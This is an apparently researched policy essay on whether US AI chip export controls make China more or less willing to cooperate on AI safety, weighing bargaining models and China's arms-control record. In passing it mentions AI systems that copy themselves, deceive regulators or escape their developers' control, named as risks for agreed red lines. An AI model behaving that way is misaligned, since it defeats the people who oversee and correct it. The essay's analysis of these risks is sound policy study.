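# Does US technology denial make China more or less willing to cooperate on AI safety?

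## US chip controls and what cooperation on AI safety would mean

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Since 2026 China has also had no access to some of the strongest American AI models. These are forms of technology denial, in which a state refuses to let a rival buy, rent or use a technology. Its main instrument is export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to listed countries or companies. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, describes the aim of the chip controls as slowing China's chip industry and keeping the American lead in the computing used for AI.

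Washington has also sought China's cooperation on AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. A dangerous system from one country can cause harm in another. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the United States and China account for most of the world's progress in AI. Rules that leave out either country would therefore miss much of the danger. In September 2026 the two governments announced official talks on AI risks and benefits. Washington calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

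US chip controls may conflict with the aim of cooperating with China on AI safety. One view is that China has more reason to accept limits if it stays behind, provided the limits also bind the leading country. The opposite view is that denying China technology removes its stake in shared rules, breeds distrust and pushes it to race. Denial may also make little difference, and Beijing may decide about safety on other grounds.

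### What the controls restrict

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve the model's output. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), performs a vast number of these operations in parallel. The chip needs fast memory beside it to supply the numbers, and it needs fast links to other chips because no single chip can train a large model.

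Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, limits what a developer can attempt. A decade ago a handful of GPUs could train a leading model, but training one now takes tens of thousands, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A developer with fewer chips must train smaller models or wait longer, and can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

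The US Commerce Department issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to send China any chip that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading AI chips, exceeded both. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips in China and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make them.

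The controls covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia kept selling by slowing the links and leaving the computing speed unchanged in the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 the Department dropped the link-speed test and began using total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers in each operation. The limit was 4,800, and the H100 scores nearly 16,000. A lower limit of 1,600 applied to chips with a lot of performance in a small area, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small, powerful chips. The Department also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

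In December 2024 the United States turned to the parts and tools China needs to make its own AI chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, and more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled US goods without a licence. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, notes that Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce much of the memory and machinery, and that Washington therefore cannot slow China much without them.

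The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. It would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with easy terms for close allies, caps for most other countries and refusal for China. It also extended controls for the first time to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but only for the most powerful models whose developers keep the weights private. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the rule as the fullest expression of the idea that chips are the chokepoint of AI development.

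The main changes since then are these:

- April 2025: the Department required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits.
- May 2025: the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: the Department began to license H20 sales.
- September 2025: it extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by half or more. In November it suspended the extension for a year.
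- January 2026: it began to consider licences for the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, case by case, and Washington put a 25% tariff on the chip.
- May 2026: it issued guidance on the licences that Chinese-headquartered companies outside China need.
- November 2026: a further chip rule, in the month of the Shenzhen summit between the two countries.

### How far behind China is

China trails the United States by much less in models than in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, while the United States kept far more, and better, chips.

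The newest estimate is that open models trail closed ones by about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models whose weights anyone can download with closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

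The lag is 64 days based on Moonshot's release of the weights on 4 November, but 52 days based on 23 October, when Moonshot first offered the model online (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The method also leaves out unreleased American models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Other measurements give a longer lag. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had examined, and put it about eight months behind. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each test problem's difficulty, using a statistical model in which the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. Some of the problems were not public, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to them. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report,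 the model looked only about two months behind.

Epoch AI, whose index also combines many tests, found that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In cybersecurity, a field close to the dangers that safety talks would cover, the best open model is China's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its lag at six to seven months.

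Headlines about the gap between American and Chinese models have varied more than the measurements. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had beaten the top American models in one set of coding tests, yet Raschka's count puts the same model 95 days behind at release. Four months later, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) said the lag could be as long as nine months. Caixin Global (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, but that is a difference in test performance and can't be converted into months. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that released Chinese models trail released American ones by about three months on general tests and about six months in cybersecurity.

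The gap in compute is much larger. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia, and that Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these differences mean Huawei would produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

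*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. The uncertainty is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

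All such counts have limits. The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's peak speed, but poor software or slow memory can keep a chip well below that speed. Chatham House notes that smuggling is reportedly widespread. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

The available evidence suggests that US chip controls account for a good deal of the compute gap. Somala and Bye trace Huawei's weaker chips to its manufacturer, SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, the tools that print a chip's circuits. Memory is a second constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. The controls do not explain the whole gap, since Epoch AI also found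 Chinese chip software buggy and badly documented, which gives Chinese developers a separate reason to prefer Western chips. But US decisions could change the gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The effect on models is harder to establish. Chatham House argues that Chinese laboratories have worked around the chip shortage with more efficient algorithms and synthetic data, and cites DeepSeek as the example. This is a stronger objection to the claim that controls can stop China from building strong models than to the claim that they slow it down, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. A Chinese official who looks at Kimi's test scores may think China has nearly caught up, while a colleague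 who looks at the chip supply may expect it to fall further behind. Any prediction of how being behind affects China's willingness to cooperate therefore depends on which view Beijing acts on.

### Five levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers acts of very different weight. In rough order of cost to the state, they are:

1. Talking. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.
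2. Stating shared principles. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain in 2023, and China co-sponsored a US-led United Nations resolution on safe AI in 2024.
3. Exchanging information or warnings. A Cold War example is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI version could cover a model that had escaped its developer's control.
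4. Accepting limits on one's own AI, such as a promise not to train models beyond a set capability until they pass agreed tests. Outside AI, China accepted a limit of this kind in 1984, when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors.
5. Accepting verification, for instance by letting foreign inspectors into data centres. China has done this for chemicals: it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit its plants.

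The boundaries between these levels are not sharp. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is formally a limit on each country's own AI, which belongs at level four, but in substance it is closer to level two because neither country is known to have given up any plan and neither can check whether the other is complying.

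A government can be eager to cooperate at the first level and unwilling at the fourth, so a claim that denial makes China "more willing" is incomplete unless it specifies the level. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the US and China and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This shared concern is a promising basis for talks, but a state may sincerely worry about a risk and still refuse to slow its own laboratories.

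It also matters who is cooperating, because Chinese scientists and companies have backed AI safety measures without committing their government. In Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from two countries, Chinese and Western scientists have called for "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed safety pledges at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but the Chinese government did not join the statement between governments.

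### How a case can count as evidence

No one can observe how China would have acted since 2022 without the chip controls, so researchers have to compare cases, starting with the order of events. If China decided on a step before the United States imposed a control, the control itself did not cause that decision, although Beijing may have been reacting to a control it expected. The date of a decision can also be hard to find, since diplomats may prepare a declaration for months before they publish it.

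Even when Beijing's position shifts after US denial, something else may have changed at the same time. In the second half of 2026, by Raschka's count, the lag of Moonshot's models at release fell from 95 days to 64. Meanwhile, American models grew stronger, and a new one set a record on Epoch AI's index. If Beijing moved towards talks in that period, it may have been responding to denial, but it may equally have felt more confident about its own models or more alarmed by what the newest models could do. The most useful cases are those in which little besides denial changed.

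Cooperation is better evidence of a real change of policy when a government has to give something up. Beijing gave up very little by sending officials to Geneva, and the Bletchley Declaration did not bind it to anything. Holding back a finished model or opening a data centre to inspectors would be a greater sacrifice, and a single act of that kind would be stronger evidence than several joint statements. Refusals can also be weak evidence, because cancelling a meeting is an easy way to protest against a new control and does not necessarily mean that a government has lost interest in AI safety.

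An agreement needs both sides to be willing, and the US has sometimes been the reluctant one. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration at first avoided the word "safety", and they quote Vice President JD Vance's declaration in early 2025 that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." If talks lapse under a US government that does not want them, or resume once it changes its mind, that is not evidence that technology denial has made China less or more willing to cooperate.

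## The argument that a weaker China has more reason to agree

Some American analysts think that chip controls and safety talks can work together, because the further China falls behind in AI, the more reason it has to want the race stopped and the more it will concede to limit American AI. Chris McGuire made the fullest case for this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia.

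### The case for maximum pressure

McGuire wants talks confined to safety, together with a "maximum pressure" campaign that closes every loophole in the export controls. He argues that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about a terrorist group with a dangerous model. Because Beijing believes it can close an eight-month gap, he thinks it is very unlikely to sign a rule that would stop it from doing so. He cites chip smuggling and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) as signs of how much Beijing wants to catch up. He adds that China sent diplomats to the 2024 talks in Geneva, where they complained about chip controls.

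He also gives historical reasons. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Earlier negotiations between Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing, but nine months after the crisis the two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

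Some scholars reject this picture of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But McGuire's argument depends only on the weaker claim that Beijing wants to close the gap and will not sign away its chance of doing so. Sebastian Mallaby, who debated the question with him in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, had just returned from meetings where Chinese academics and company heads argued at length about how to keep models in line with human intentions. That is good evidence of concern among researchers, but little evidence of what the leadership would trade for safety.

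The next step in the argument is that Washington can change Beijing's calculation. McGuire writes that much tighter controls could extend the US lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, which leaves Chinese developers dependent on American chips that they buy, rent through the cloud or smuggle. In the Council on Foreign Relations debate, he said that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud, and that without American supplies China might be unable to train a frontier model in a reasonable time by 2027 or 2028.

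McGuire gives no calculation that converts a gap in compute into months of lag, and the evidence from 2026 gives his argument little support. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's lag shrank by a third in the second half of the year, while the chip controls were in force. Distillation may be one reason, and McGuire concedes that it helps China more as American models improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, and attributes 81% of the follower's initial progress to knowledge that spreads from the leader. That figure follows from assumed inputs, and nobody has measured it. If it is even roughly right, chip controls alone would affect the smaller part of what keeps China close.

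McGuire thinks that if China saw the American lead growing and regarded American AI as a profound danger, it would welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on the United States. China would have little leverage, so it would have to accept limits on itself in exchange. It would also keep its word, because it would fear that the United States, with its superior models, would detect cheating and retaliate.

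This last step is the weakest. McGuire says any agreement made today would be impossible to verify, but he does not explain how a larger lead would solve that. Stronger American models might help analysts search satellite images or intercepted messages, but they would not give anyone access to a Chinese data centre. A larger American lead would also make it harder for Beijing to catch the United States cheating, and Beijing's reason for agreeing would be to limit the United States.

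McGuire's plan would keep export controls out of the talks altogether, so China could not get chips by agreeing to anything. He rejected two alternatives as gambles: loosening the controls and trusting China to comply, or waiting for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing as the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Moscow.

### Other versions of the argument

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument during the Beijing summit. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported his view that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the US was ahead in AI, and that there would be no talks if China were ahead. Bessent was a negotiator describing his own side's strength, so he may have overstated its effect. Axios' *AI+ Government* also observed that the American lead might be slim. If Bessent was right, however, a lead of about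 eight months was already enough to make China willing to talk. The protocol he described was meant to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and it required neither country to hold back its own AI. His remark therefore supports the claim that weakness makes China willing to talk and exchange practices, but leaves open whether China would accept limits.

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, wrote *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) just after visiting Beijing. Every Chinese official and adviser he met complained about export controls, limits on renting compute and the Entity List, then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall took this as proof that pressure works, and he thought the 2024 talks had failed for lack of leverage. He proposed a "competition floor", above which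 the United States would tighten controls and compete without restraint, and below which the two countries would coordinate on weaponised and runaway AI.

The same conversations can also be read another way, because people who want the controls lifted have good reason to suggest a friendlier subject. One exchange that Beall reports also counts against his conclusion. When he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the missile crisis to build nuclear coordination, his counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

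*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which a weak China gets a treaty largely on its own terms. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will soon produce something far more powerful, and it threatens war. The two governments then agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly. Monitoring falls mainly on the United States, because China has so little compute to monitor, and China may also receive access to the previous generation of models. Being behind makes this treaty attractive because the leader carries most of the burden. McGuire expects the reverse. The difference is the threat of war, which gives China considerable leverage in the scenario.

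The leader would also give up more in a general halt than the laggard, which has no lead to lose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans, and it lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. This difference gives China more reason to welcome such a treaty only if Beijing expects to stay behind in a continued race.

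### What denial does to the bargaining

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next country. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war destroys things of value, there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. An AI race that might end in disaster has the same structure. The following example, which uses invented numbers, applies Fearon's approach to show how the gap could affect the incentive to sign.

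Suppose winning the race is worth 100, and an unrestrained race ends in disaster for both countries with probability 0.2. If there is no disaster, China wins with probability 0.4. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32 to China and 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 to the United States. An agreement that avoids the disaster leaves the whole 100 to divide. China gains if it gets more than 32 and the United States gains if it keeps more than 48, so both gain if China's share is between 32 and 52. Now suppose technology denial cuts China's chance of winning to 0.1.

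| | Before denial | After denial |
|---|---|---|
| China's chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value of racing to China | 32 | 8 |
| Value of racing to the United States | 48 | 72 |
| Share for China that suits both | 32 to 52 | 8 to 28 |

In this example, denial makes China willing to accept a deal that gives it 20, as McGuire predicts. Before denial, China would have refused because it expected more from racing. But denial also raises what the United States demands. Washington can now expect 72 from racing, so it would refuse an equal split, which both countries would have accepted before.

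The range of possible deals is 20 wide in both columns. This width is the value that the race would be expected to destroy, 0.2 × 100, and does not depend on China's chance of winning. Denial therefore changes how much each side can get from a deal, but does not widen the range. A greater shared danger would widen it. If the probability of disaster rises to 0.4 while China's chance of winning stays at 0.1, racing is worth 6 to China and 54 to the United States, so both sides would do better with any deal that gives China between 6 and 46. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest.

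Restraint also means losing some of AI's benefits, which narrows the range of agreements both countries would accept. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, calls AI disarmament a nonstarter for this reason. A country that gives up missiles saves money for other things, but one that gives up frontier models also gives up medicines, scientific results and economic growth. If a treaty in the example meant losing 20 in benefits, 80 would remain to divide. The two countries together expect the same amount from racing, so neither would have any reason to sign. A narrow rule against dangerous uses gives up less than a general pause, so it leaves more to divide.

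Real agreements also come in only a few forms, and a negotiator can't offer China a share of 23 as easily as a share of 20. The simplest rule to write, the same ceiling for both countries, may be close to the equal split that Washington refuses after denial. The example leaves out resentment, which could lead China to reject a share that is better for it than racing.

### Whether a close race favours a truce

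If denial makes the leading country harder to satisfy, an agreement might be easier to reach when the race is even. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue for this with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead should run, but two runners who both start at the line should agree to cancel, because each has a serious chance of dying and neither needs the money that badly. Likewise, a country that is averse to ruin should be more willing to stop the closer the race looks.

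They acknowledge the difficulty that an AI race has no fixed finish, and that each extra step ahead may be worth more than the one before, especially if AI speeds up its own development. They say such a race has "momentum". They answer that momentum gives a country that is far ahead more reason to press on, but gives two countries that are level very little extra reason, because the first steps out of a tie bring the smallest rewards and the rival can cancel them by investing just as much.

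Most of this concerns the leader in the race. The runner who is 9.5 miles behind has the most reason to call it off, so the analogy supports McGuire's view of China but not his view of the United States. It therefore doesn't refute the claim that denial makes China more willing to cooperate, but it is a serious objection to the hope that denial will produce an agreement. McGuire's plan needs an American government that has a lead of up to two years and still agrees to hold something back. He can reply only that the American concessions would be modest and that Washington also wants to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

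A second reply concerns enforcement. A pause is safe for a country only if it can discover cheating and restart its own programme before the cheat overtakes it. Gan measures the monitoring this requires by the expected number of findings per month if one country cheats. The required number is 0.383 divided by the months available for a response, where 0.383 represents how tempting it is to cheat and comes from assumed payoffs. In the baseline, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. With 12 months to respond, the requirement is 0.032 findings per month.

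If the follower has as much compute as the leader but still lags by six months, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the requirement rises to 0.087, about 2.7 times as high. In Gan's baseline, neither country would accept more than 0.056, because beyond that point the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperation. With these numbers, the gap in compute makes the pause enforceable, which is an argument for chip controls that McGuire does not make. However, the gap reassures only the leader. Gan derives how long the leader has to respond to Chinese cheating, but assumes that China would have 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. A China short of chips might need far longer to recover lost ground.

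Another danger of a wide gap is that the country behind may see no benefit in either racing or signing an agreement. Goldstein and Salib warn that it may attack the leader before the leader's military advantage becomes permanent. The scenario in which China obtains a treaty by threatening war starts from the same fear. Both are conjectures, and no AI race has gone far enough to test them.

### The fear of permanent second place

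China might reject a treaty that is better for it than this year's race if the treaty fixes its position for good. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They still support conditional denial, in which the United States threatens to throttle trade unless China accepts a deal that binds both countries. McGuire wants the United States to throttle trade first, make its lead as large as possible, and negotiate later.

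China's record in arms control is the best available test of this fear. China was weaker than the United States in every case below, but the terms it was offered varied.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China, which had not yet built a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud that would preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and it exploded its first device in October 1964. The ban would have made it much harder for China to get the bomb, while the three signatories already had theirs and could keep testing underground. China had also just been denied technology by Moscow, which had promised it a sample bomb but refused in 1959 to deliver it, giving Soviet test-ban talks with the West as a reason. China then built the bomb alone. The wider quarrel between Beijing and Moscow makes it hard to say how much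 the denial contributed to China's rejection of the treaty, but being far behind clearly did not make China want it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required less of China. It recognised countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, so China could have joined and kept its arsenal. But as McGuire pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations debate, China stayed out until 1992. By then it was also giving Washington pledges on missile exports. Joining the treaty limited what China could pass on to other countries but did not limit its own weapons.

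The 1996 test ban is the best example for McGuire's argument. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, and China signed it after 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. China had far less test data, yet it accepted a rule that would make it very hard to catch up. But it had continued testing until late July 1996, two months before it signed, so it had probably learned what it most needed for its next generation of warheads. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), US and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss American allegations that China has resumed testing.

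China has refused every limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives this disparity as the reason China has less motivation to accept limits. Beijing's traditional position is that the two larger powers must first make deep cuts. President Trump said in November 2026 that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000. Later that day the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no limits. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi Jinping's statement did not repeat the demand for prior cuts. This omission is weak evidence of a new policy, especially since China dropped the previous nuclear talks after a single meeting in November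 2023, in protest at American arms transfers to Taiwan.

China has itself sought limits on weapons in space. It and Russia proposed a treaty in 2008, and a revised one in 2014, to ban weapons in orbit, where Beijing feared American missile defences. Washington objected that the draft had no means of verification and did not cover ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, like the one China had used to destroy one of its own satellites in 2007. As McGuire would expect, a weaker country was trying to restrain a stronger one, but the treaty would not have restricted China's own main weapon.

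Weakness alone can't explain these choices, since China was the weaker side each time but chose differently. It refused rules that would have stopped it before it had what it thought it needed, and it signed or proposed rules that limited it little or mainly limited the United States. Beijing would probably see a pause in frontier AI as more like the 1963 ban than the 1996 one, because it would stop China while the United States still had the better models and most of the chips. This is a problem for McGuire, who expects China to accept the larger share of the limits.

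He could answer that nuclear weapons are a special case. A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack are enough to deter a country that has thousands, so China can safely refuse a treaty and stay behind. Nobody knows of a level of AI that would be enough to deter a country with more advanced AI. If a two-year lead would allow the United States to disable Chinese defences, China could not safely remain behind, and a poor treaty might be better than none. The argument from weakness therefore depends on Beijing believing that a lead in AI can be decisive. Negotiators could also make China's second place less permanent, for instance by giving the treaty a fixed end date or by giving China access to older American models, as in the one-sided scenario.

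### When China expects to catch up

A bargain that suits both countries when they sign it may not last. Fearon called this a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. In the earlier example, the deal gives China 20 when its chance of winning is 0.1. If China builds its own chip industry during the agreement and its chance recovers to 0.4, racing becomes worth 32, more than the deal. Washington can foresee this and may decline to sign, or it might insist on holding back China's chip industry, in which case the treaty would freeze Chinese inferiority after all. This is a practical problem, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make up much of its memory shortfall by 2028.

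In the naval treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. Its reason for agreeing fits McGuire's argument, since the United States could easily have outbuilt it. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, says the arrangement appeared to work for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction while the other navies had organised themselves around the limits. The article also cites as a warning the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, under which the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme while remaining a member. R Street concludes that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding, since AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage that inspectors could measure.

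Monitoring chips may be a way to verify an AI agreement. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Because frontier training needs so many chips, a large project would be hard to hide, although better algorithms steadily reduce the number a violator would need.

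Such a treaty becomes harder to sustain over time, even when both countries comply. In Gan's model, both keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that cheated could catch up in 12 months at the start but in only 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation stops being worthwhile once that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 19. Verified safety research by both countries delays this to month 26, and halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 32. These dates depend on illustrative payoffs, but they suggest that an agreement between unequal powers should be short and open to renegotiation, so that China can improve its terms as it grows stronger without breaking the treaty.

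McGuire tries to remove the cause of the commitment problem. He says no effective agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up, so he would tighten the controls until it stops believing this. If this worked and both governments expected the American lead to grow every year, China would be the one worrying that a stronger partner would reopen the bargain. China would then do best to sign early, while the United States would do best to wait for better terms. Before the Beijing summit, McGuire did advise Trump to use the meeting to prepare the conditions for an agreement and leave the agreement itself for later.

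## The argument that denial gives China reasons to refuse

McGuire's plan assumes that tighter controls would worsen China's prospects in the race without otherwise changing its attitude to an agreement. His critics think denial also affects what China could gain from an agreement and how it views the country proposing one. They point to four effects. If China is cut off from the best AI, it may gain little from rules about that technology (lost stake). It may see safety proposals as further attempts to hold it back (distrust). It may put catching up ahead of caution (racing). Or it may build its own chips and international forums until it no longer needs what Washington can offer (exit).

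Critics of the controls often fail to separate these effects, but evidence for one can be evidence against another. For instance, a country racing to develop AI would buy the best foreign chips it could get, while a country determined to stop relying on foreign technology might turn them down.

### Lost stake

Rules on AI can benefit a country by protecting it from harm or by giving it a share in the technology, and denial takes away the share. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, argued in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, mid-2025) that US policy had blocked progress towards an international safety regime. He wrote that no guardrails could win worldwide acceptance without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. He wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to admit Chinese companies. He also suggested building confidence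 by easing the controls on chips used to run finished models.

Some Chinese scholars care more about having a say in the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants China and the US to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

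The clearest case of exclusion is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Anthropic gave access to organisations that wanted to harden their systems, a group that grew to 150 in 15 countries. The group included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A rule that kept such models away from criminals would still protect a Chinese bank, but the bank could not use Mythos to repair its own software.

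Beijing's interest in rules seems to have risen after this, when it should have fallen if lost stake were the main effect of denial. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay that cited Mythos as an example of risks that only China and the United States could lead the world in managing. Beijing agreed to official talks the same week. A country excluded from a dangerous technology is still exposed to its risks, and may find them more alarming. The essay and the agreement to talk are good evidence against lost stake as an obstacle to talks. They are much weaker evidence about whether China would accept limits on its own models, because Beijing would then be giving something up and might want access in return.

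In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes one way to give China a stake in safety rules. A neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control, and auditors would test every model, including open Chinese ones, against them. American websites and cloud companies could then host any foreign model that passed. This would give Chinese developers a secure place in a market from which US politicians are now trying to remove them.

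### Distrust

In her post "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", the researcher Zilan Qian objects to how American safety researchers talk about chip controls. According to Silicon Ranch's reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Qian argues that confusing export controls with AI safety harms the cause of AI safety in China and abroad. She describes American researchers who told Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assumed that the colleagues supported it. A Chinese listener who hears "safety" used for a policy of holding China back has reason to be wary the next time an American proposes a safety measure.

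Chinese policy experts describe the same suspicion. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, complained that US efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) counts such interference as a safety concern alongside faulty applications and the risks of future AI. Yet she lists the Bletchley Declaration and a United Nations resolution that China led in 2024 among China's contributions. Both came after the first broad chip controls, so the controls had not stopped Beijing from stating shared principles.

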